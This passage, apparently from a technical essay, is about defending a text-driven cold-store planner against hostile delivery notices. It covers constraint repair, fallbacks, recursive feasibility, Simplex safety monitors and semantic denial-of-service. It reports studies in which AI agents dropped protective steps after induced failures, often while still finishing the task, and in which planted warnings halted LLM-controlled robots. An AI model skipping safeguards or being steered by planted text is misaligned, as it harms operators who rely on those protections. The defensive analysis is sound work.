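| OptiChat | User | Solver | Only limits the user names can change |

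The drone planner's restrictions would protect the cold store's cooling requirement but not the manager's cap. The planner only separates safety conditions from the rest of the task, and the manager's cap and the haulier's cap would both belong to the task. The cold store would need at least one more category, so that the model could relax a haulier's request but not the manager's.

With that change, letting the model choose between two kinds of relaxation would be fairly safe. The software would already have chosen to relax the haulier's constraint, p1 ≤ 20. The model could then either raise the cap to 30 kW for the whole hour or keep it at 20 kW for 40 minutes and allow full power for the remaining 20 minutes. Both options deliver 30 kilowatt-hours in the first hour and leave the manager's cap unchanged. If the attacker's text influenced the choice, it would affect only how the plant departed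 from the attacker's own request.

### A second chance for the attacker

A language model that repairs an infeasible problem has to judge which requirement matters least, so a sentence that had no effect during constraint extraction can determine which requirement is dropped. Suppose the delivery notice adds that the first-hour limit protects people working on the wiring, while any second-hour limit is only a target. The extraction model may ignore this because it doesn't state a constraint, and a filter that looks for injected commands may let it through because it doesn't give an instruction. But a repair model that reads the notice again could treat it as a reason to drop the manager's cap.

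OptiRepair, DRAGO and the drone planner all give the model the original description during a repair, because without it the model could less easily infer what the user wanted. This is reasonable when the description has one trusted author. If the description includes documents from outsiders, designers can withhold it and give the repair model only the constraints and their provenance labels.

Even then, some of the attacker's words could reach the model. In OptiRepair, the model selects constraints by name. If the extraction model had named the haulier's cap "staff_safety_limit" after reading the notice, that name could make a repair model less likely to change it. A retry loop like ORPilot's returns the whole previous program, including any comments in which a language model repeated the notice's claims. The software should remove comments and give each constraint a neutral name, such as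 "constraint 17, from a haulage firm".

The model's goal is also a problem. If success means that the solver finds a plan, removing either cap counts as success, and a model that chose between them at random would remove the manager's half the time. A better model would still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If it chose wrongly in 5% of conflicts, independently each time, an attacker who caused 14 conflicts would have a better than even chance of getting the manager's cap removed at least once.

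The tests by Xie, Ao and colleagues, and Vaccarino and colleagues did not include an attacker who tried to influence the repair. Their success rates are evidence about honest mistakes and randomly planted errors, but only weak evidence of how often a model would favour a well-written delivery notice.

### When the attacker causes the failure

A related experiment includes an attacker but no solver or planted text. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose tasks included a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it. The attacker could make this step fail temporarily but couldn't alter the agent's instructions. When the step failed, the agent had to decide for itself how to continue.

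Ma and colleagues tested seven language models on 12 tasks. Agents dropped a protection after a failure in 41 of 249 runs when the failures targeted the protective step, compared with 9 of 247 when the failures were random. Part of that gap arose because agents encountered failures at different rates in the two conditions. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a protection after a failure, it still completed its task, so checking only the result would have found nothing wrong. Some agents also skipped protections without any failure, in 84 of 251 runs.

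Telling the agent about the failure did not reliably stop it from proceeding. In a follow-up experiment, agents continued with an unprotected action in 68 runs after a verification tool had correctly reported to them that the protection was missing. A repair model might similarly fail to follow a prompt to respect the manager's priority.

Ma and colleagues then moved enforcement outside the language model. Their system, ARGUS, keeps a separate record of the conditions that each sensitive action must meet. If the agent changes its plan, the conditions stay the same, and ordinary code checks them immediately before the action. This experiment had 97 losses of protection without enforcement and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it.

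However, blocking unsafe actions often left the task unfinished. After failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the system only blocked it, and 21 of 33 when the system also indicated which alternatives were allowed. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but the same approach could help the cold store. If the software rejects a repair because it changes the manager's cap, the rejection message to the repair model can specify that only the haulier's constraint can change.

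ARGUS also has to check that permission is still valid. In scripted tests, a version that relied on earlier approvals carried out all 112 actions whose authorisation had since changed or become unavailable, while a version that checked again just before acting rejected all of them. Suppose the cold store's manager agrees at nine o'clock to exceed the second-hour cap, then withdraws permission half an hour later. The software should check permission again before the plant starts the second hour, instead of relying on the approval stored with the plan.

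### Limiting what the model can change

In a pipeline that reads documents from outsiders, a language model should not decide whose constraint to relax. Code can decide that from the provenance labels, using the ranking by authority described earlier, and the solver can calculate the smallest necessary change. The model can then propose how to adjust the constraint the code selected.

The software should compare the complete set of constraints before and after each proposal. Every fixed invariant and every constraint from a higher-ranked source must remain, with the same numbers. This would catch the deletion of a manager's cap, which DRAGO's checks might miss, and an increase in a cap from 30 kW to 40 kW. The comparison is easy if the model returns structured constraints, but much harder if, as in ORPilot, the model rewrites the whole program, because two programs can express the same constraint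 in different ways.

The misread cap from the start of this section needs an exception, because the wrong figure carries the manager's authority. The software could ask the extraction model to read the manager's note again without any other document, so a haulier's text could not influence the result. But a second reading often repeats the first mistake. On one set of 500 logic problems, Vaccarino and colleagues found that three separate attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed on only seven, although the model got nearly a quarter of the problems wrong.

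Rereading the manager's note after every conflict also carries a small risk, because an attacker can keep causing conflicts until the model misreads 30 as 80. The software should therefore keep the original figure until the manager confirms a change or ordinary code finds clear evidence of a mistake. In this case, a search of the note would show that it contains 30 and not 13.

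## What should the system do when it has no solution in time?

Some conflicts take too long to repair before the plant needs a decision, and others need an answer from a manager who is unavailable. The cooling plant still has to run at some power in the meantime, so the designers need to choose its fallback action in advance.

Suppose the plant is about to start the plan (40, 20), which the solver found when the goods needed 60 kilowatt-hours. A late delivery raises the need to 75, and the haulier's cap, p1 ≤ 20, arrives at the same time. That cap and the manager's cap of 30 kW on the second hour limit the plant to 50 kilowatt-hours, so the solver reports that the problem is infeasible.

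### Five possible fallbacks

The software could keep the last valid plan, as the power-allocation system described earlier keeps its last valid settings. Here, the old plan of (40, 20) delivers only 60 kilowatt-hours, which would leave the goods 15 short. An old plan is safe only if it still satisfies the invariants from the plant's current state, so the software should check this first. If the need had stayed at 60, the old plan would have been a good fallback that also respected the manager's cap. But it ignores new requests, so an attacker who keeps the conflict going blocks everyone else's requests.

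Solving with only the invariants would allow (50, 25), which delivers the full 75. It would also allow (25, 50), and the solver would return that plan if electricity were cheaper in the second hour. An attacker could then remove the manager's cap just by causing a conflict. The software should therefore first solve with both the invariants and the manager's constraints, using the relaxation rules described earlier, and drop the manager's constraints only if that also fails.

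A simple backup controller, such as a thermostat, doesn't need a plan. It could run the plant at full power until the goods reach their target temperature, delivering 50 kilowatt-hours in the first hour and 25 in the second, whatever the delivery notice contained. This costs more when electricity is expensive in the first hour, and it works only if full power is enough to cool the goods from their current temperature.

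Stopping suits a machine that is harmless when idle, but a cold store warms up while its plant is off. At 50 kW the plant needs 90 minutes to deliver 75 kilowatt-hours, so it can be idle for at most 30 minutes of the two hours. To stay within the manager's cap as well, it has to deliver 45 kilowatt-hours in the first hour, which takes 54 minutes and leaves only six minutes of that hour for standing idle. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself. *RISK* (2026), a study of industrial control systems, gives the example of a factory robot that could drop its workpiece if an operator shut it down abruptly.

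Handing over to a person works only if that person can act before the margin runs out, and something else has to run the plant until then. The handover can also give an attacker new access. *Safety Graph* (2026) used planning software to search for attacks on a model of an industrial reactor. When the model included the staff's response to a fault, the software found a new attack in which that response let the attacker reach a workstation and upload malicious control code from it.

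| Fallback action | Safe if | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last valid plan | The plan still satisfies the invariants from the current state | New requests have no effect |
| Solve with the invariants only | A plan exists and the solver finds it in time | Legitimate extracted constraints disappear |
| Switch to a backup controller | The controller can keep the system within its limits from the current state | Higher costs or worse performance |
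| Stop | The system stays safe until someone restarts it | An outage |
| Hand over to a person | The person can act in time and another fallback covers the wait | A distracted operator, and perhaps new access |

The thermostat is the best last resort for the cold store because it depends on neither the solver nor the text. The software can alert the manager while the thermostat runs.

### Proving that the next problem has a solution

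When a planner solves a new problem every hour, control engineers can often prove that the next problem will also have a solution, rather than assume that the last plan is still valid. This property is recursive feasibility, introduced earlier. The proof builds the next solution from the current one.

Suppose the planner has found N inputs, u0 to u(N−1), that satisfy every constraint and bring the system into a terminal set. Inside that set, a known safe action keeps the system there. The system carries out u0 and, if the model is accurate, arrives exactly where the plan predicted. The next problem then has at least this solution:

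u1, u2, …, u(N−1), followed by the safe action.

The planner has already checked that the first N − 1 of these inputs satisfy the constraints, and the last one does so by the definition of the terminal set. The same argument applies at every later step, so one solution at the start guarantees a solution from then on.

To apply this to the cold store, let r be its reserve of cooling in kilowatt-hours, with r = 0 when the goods are at their target temperature. Heat leaking in uses up 30 kilowatt-hours every hour. The reserve may fall as low as −20 during a plan but must return to at least 0 by the end. Starting from r = 0, the plant must therefore deliver 60 kilowatt-hours over two hours, as in the original example.

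The plan (40, 20) takes the reserve from 0 to 10 and back to 0. After the first hour, the planner drops the 40, keeps the 20 and adds 30, which exactly offsets the heat leaking in. This shifted plan, (20, 30), takes the reserve from 10 to 0 and holds it there. It may not be optimal, but the planner has it before the solver starts. *Certificate-Carrying Distributed Model Predictive Control on Product Manifolds with SO(3)* (2026) proves recursive feasibility for a group of cooperating controllers and notes that the shifted plan can therefore serve as a fallback at every step.

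The simplest version of the proof requires a perfect model. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) first assumes that its model and its forecast of disease transmission are exact, then adds a more cautious version that tolerates limited forecast errors. In the cold store, an open door would let in extra heat and could make the shifted plan inadequate, so the designers would need to leave some margin.

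### How a new constraint breaks the proof

Suppose that after the first hour, a delivery notice caps the power at 25 kW for the next two hours. The shifted plan, (20, 30), violates the cap, so the proof no longer applies. The plan (25, 25) would still work, but the planner has to find it. With a cap of 24 kW, the plant could deliver only 48 of the 50 kilowatt-hours it needs, and no plan would be valid.

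The proof depends on earlier checks staying valid, and a new constraint can invalidate them. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) requires that the set of permitted states for each future moment never shrinks from one step to the next. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) requires that its uncertainty about the system never grows. An extracted constraint can shrink the set of permitted plans at any time, and an attacker can choose the constraint that shrinks it most.

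Designers can restore the proof by having the software accept a new constraint only if the backup plan satisfies it. The backup plan (20, 30) violates the 25 kW cap, so the software would either reject the cap or look for another backup plan. It could use (25, 25) followed by 30 kW in every later hour, because the cap will have expired by then.

The check has to cover those later hours. If the notice gave no end date, the plan (25, 25) would satisfy the cap, but the safe action of 30 kW would not. A planner that checked only the next two hours would accept the cap and run the plant at 25 kW. An hour later it would have a reserve of 5 and need 55 kWh over two hours, but the cap would allow only 50.

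*Safe Exploration and Escape Local Minima with Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses a similar idea for systems that learn about their constraints as they go. The planner computes an ambitious trajectory and a backup trajectory together. Changes in the estimated constraints may invalidate the ambitious trajectory at the next step, so the proof uses only the backup.

This rule has the same weakness as an admission test that checks requests in order of arrival, because a haulier's earlier request could block the manager's. The software should therefore ignore all lower-ranked constraints when it looks for a backup plan that satisfies the manager's request.

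### Safety filters and the Simplex architecture

A safety filter sits between a controller and the physical system and changes any command that would lead to danger. In the common form that Du and Chan describe, a function h(x) is at least zero whenever the system is safe. The filter looks for the command u closest to the proposed command, u_nom:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to a limit on how fast h(x) may fall.

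The limit tightens as h(x) approaches zero, so the system cannot cross the boundary. In an hourly version for the cold store, running at a proposed 5 kW from r = 0 would take the reserve to −25. The filter would raise the power to 10 kW, the smallest change that keeps the reserve at −20 or above.

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that approves a command only if it can find a plan that leads from the resulting state to a safe set. If it can't, the system follows the plan found at an earlier step. The system therefore has a defined response to an infeasible problem, provided that the filter has found a plan at least once.

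But the filter is itself an optimisation problem, and a small modelling error can leave it without a solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and gradually brings the system back to a state where the original filter works again. In a text-driven pipeline, neither problem should include constraints extracted from the text, because the sentence that stopped the planner could then stop the filter too.

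The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers and switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance primary controller that engineers can't fully verify, a backup controller, and a monitor that selects which one to use. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, for instance, the backup is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. In the cold store, the language model and solver would be the primary controller, and the thermostat would be the backup.

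The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can do this indefinitely from that state. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

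Suppose the cooling plant takes ten minutes to reach full power. The reserve can fall by 5 kilowatt-hours in that time, so the store is recoverable only while the reserve is at least −15. If the monitor checks every six minutes, the reserve can fall by another 3 between checks, so the monitor should switch once the reserve drops below −12. The monitor should also switch if the solver has no plan by its deadline, even if the goods are still cold.

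Engineers traditionally verify the backup controller in advance, which favours simple controllers because they are easier to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this step. They proved the design safe and demonstrated it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft whose controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. With such checks, a cold store could use a second, smaller optimisation problem as its backup. That backup could also run out of time, so the system would need a stored plan to use if it did. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs of this kind that use stored safe profiles after a timeout.

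All of these designs protect safety better than availability. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile networks, points out that an attacker who can push the system to the switching threshold controls the switch. In the cold store, anyone who can cause a conflict can also control the switch.

### Can a fixed rule be safe?

Wong and colleagues doubt that any fixed default action would be safe in driving. On a highway with a speed-limit sign, the safest action depends on whether the car needs to change lanes, the speed of the car in front and much else. They conclude that designers can't write a rule for every situation, because there can be infinitely many.

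This is a good argument against a rule such as "always brake", but a car can compute a new backup for its current situation in every planning cycle. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes how:

1. The planner proposes a short stretch of driving, followed by a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state.
2. It checks that the whole trajectory is safe, whatever other road users might do.
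3. If the check succeeds, the car drives the short stretch and the planner starts again.
4. If the planner can't find a safe trajectory, the car carries out the manoeuvre that it checked in the previous cycle.

The car always has a safe manoeuvre available, by the same reasoning as in the recursive-feasibility proof. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) adds a time limit. If the planner doesn't find a new safe plan in time, the car brakes within the area it has already verified, so a slow solver has the same effect as an infeasible problem. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must supply both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one.

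*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) bases the guarantee on the assumptions that the car starts in a safe state and that the planner never underestimates where other road users could go. In practice, the planner assumes that road users obey traffic rules, so a driver who runs a red light could invalidate the backup. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a single sensing or timing fault can disable both the main plan and the backup.

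The reply still answers most of Wong and colleagues' objection. A constraint that arrives in the current cycle can't have affected a backup calculated in the previous one. But if the designers allow extracted constraints into the backup calculation, an attacker can damage the backup before causing the conflict.

Fixed rules can work in narrower tasks. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs controllers from written requirements. One language model turns the requirements into numerical targets, and a solver looks for a controller that meets them. If there is no solution, or tests find a problem, another language model adjusts the targets. When a language model fails to give a usable answer, fixed rules take its place.

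GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini rarely needed the fixed rules. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B fell back on them 15% of the time, and Llama-4 Maverick, which struggled with conflicting requirements, did so 35% of the time. With the rules in place, the weaker models still succeeded more than 85% of the time. The experiment covered only 14 standard design problems, with no attacker and no physical system that depended on a timely answer. "Success" meant only that the controller was stable. In one example, the user asked for an overshoot below 10%, and the final design had 34.2%.

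The same system has a fallback that could favour an attacker. Its instructions tell the first model to give explicit requirements high or critical priority, and the second to relax the lowest-priority ones when no solution exists. If such a system read text from outsiders, a hostile requirement with an exact number could outrank a vaguer request from the manager. If ten rounds of adjustment don't satisfy every target, the software chooses the design with the fewest violations, so an attacker could also gain by adding more requirements.

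### Stops that anyone can trigger

Designers often make stopping the default because it seems cautious. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studied how an overly cautious planner can stop a self-driving car permanently. It calls such flaws semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities.

Protesters from a group called Safe Street Rebel exploited such a stop in San Francisco in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise driverless taxis. MPR News' *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* (2023) reported that the cars turned on their hazard lights and stayed where they were, and that the group did this dozens of times over a few months. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that the cars remained stuck until a technician came to reset them.

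The protesters didn't need to know how the software worked. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said they had misunderstood the software, but SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self-Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023) noted that neither company would confirm or deny that a cone could stop its cars.

Others have used the stop against passengers. Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her* (2024) describes how two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi in San Francisco that year to trap the woman inside while one of them demanded her phone number. As its designers intended, the car did not drive into them, but this left her unable to get away for several minutes.

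The weakness was still there in late 2026, when a man in Denver blocked Waymo taxis with his car, placed cones around them and threw eggs at them. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs* reports at least 30 incidents since the service began there in September. Designers can't count on the law to deter this kind of attack. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges because they saw no damage to the cars, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*.

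Making the cars less cautious has its own risks. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, stopped Waymos blocked flooded streets in San Francisco until the company suspended service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Many cars met the same conditions at once and responded the same way, even though nobody had attacked them. A hostile notice sent to every cold store that used the same software could have a similar effect.

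Unlike the robotaxi cases, an experiment on robots controlled by language models involved planted text. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) added safety warnings of one to five tokens to a robot's audio input. The model treated them as genuine alerts and halted. The strongest defences reduced complete halts on some models, but the robots then got stuck acknowledging the warnings or raised false alarms. Several different warnings worked better than one repeated warning, which suggests that the models treated different warnings as corroborating each other. Steinberg and Gal blame the architecture, which passes speech from unverified sources straight to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

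An attacker gains less if the fallback keeps providing the service. Suppose the goods need 60 kilowatt-hours and electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour in the first hour and €0.10 in the second. The best plan under the manager's cap uses 30 kilowatt-hours in each hour and costs €12. The thermostat's plan uses 50 in the first hour and 10 in the second, and costs €16. With the thermostat as the fallback, the attacker could add €4 to the bill but could not make the goods warm up.

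### Time limits

The software should set its time limit by working backwards from the last moment the fallback could start and still succeed. If the goods need 75 kilowatt-hours and the plant stands idle while it waits for a plan, that moment comes after 30 minutes, or after six if the manager's cap has to hold. If checking and starting the fallback takes three minutes, the software has 27 minutes to extract the constraints and solve the problem, or three minutes with the cap.

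It is better to start the thermostat first and replace it when a valid plan arrives. A late plan then costs money but doesn't use up the margin. A separate timer should enforce the time limit, because a frozen solver can't stop itself.

Attackers can also use up the margin before anything triggers an alarm. In *RISK*'s robot example, the attacker makes many small changes to the robot's speed. The control system eventually detects the unusual number of requests, blocks them and alerts the operator, but by then slowing the robot can no longer restore safe operation. In the cold store, several modest caps could each pass inspection while the reserve fell from 0 to −20. The monitor therefore needs to track the reserve as well as the solver's status.

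### Quarantining the source

The thermostat keeps the goods cold, but the hostile constraint will cause the same conflict in the next planning round unless the software removes it. Quarantine means holding back a source's constraints until a person or a separate check clears them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, recommends combining last-minute safety checks with provenance, because the safety checks may detect danger only after an attack has disrupted the service.

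The software can use the test in order of authority described earlier to check whether the conflict depends on the haulier's constraints, and hold those back if it does. It shouldn't quarantine every source in the conflict, because that would include the manager, whose cap is part of it.

An attacker may still get an honest firm quarantined. Suppose the manager's cap leaves 20 kilowatt-hours for new loads. The attacker declares a load that needs 10, which the software accepts. An honest firm then declares one that needs 15. The honest firm's notice triggers the conflict, although either load would fit without the other. The software should therefore start by holding back only the conflicting constraints, from both firms, and continue to accept harmless information such as arrival times. It should also tell the firms what it has held back, so that an honest firm can phone the manager.

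Blocking a whole source makes sense after repeated conflicts, but an attacker with several accounts can cause more conflicts before they are all blocked. If the software blocks a source after its third conflict and each conflict puts the plant in fallback for an hour, one account can cause three hours of fallback and ten accounts can cause 30. When the total hours in fallback get too high, the software could temporarily stop accepting constraints from any outside source. That would shut out honest hauliers, but the plant could return to the manager's plan.

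Quarantine also can't restore lost cooling, so it comes too late for a delayed contradiction of the kind described earlier.

### Leaving fallback

Leaving fallback too early can cause the same failure again. Before the cold store's software returns to normal operation, it should remove or relax the constraint that caused the conflict, solve a new optimisation problem from the plant's current state, and confirm that the new plan has a valid backup. It shouldn't resume the plan it abandoned, because the reserve has changed since then.

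Engineers usually require the system to stay in fallback for a minimum time, called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to ensure the backup controller has stabilised the system before the main controller takes over again. Without this delay, the system could switch back and forth and become unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. The cold store could also use separate thresholds, entering fallback when the reserve drops below −12 and leaving only when it is back at 0.

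A long dwell time helps an attacker because each notice causes a longer disruption. With a 30-minute dwell time, 48 well-timed notices would keep the plant in fallback all day. Quarantine reduces this risk. A quick return is safer when a missing plan triggered the fallback and the reserve never fell.

Some systems can't resume without help. *Physical AI* points out that a safe stop doesn't ensure a robot can finish its task. In its example, a robot carrying a mug stops because its path has entered a restricted area. Before it moves again, it has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable, and determine what remains of the task. It may need a person's help or have to give up. If recovery needs a technician, as it did for the robotaxis in 2023, an attacker who can trigger stops faster than technicians can clear them will keep part of the fleet out of service.
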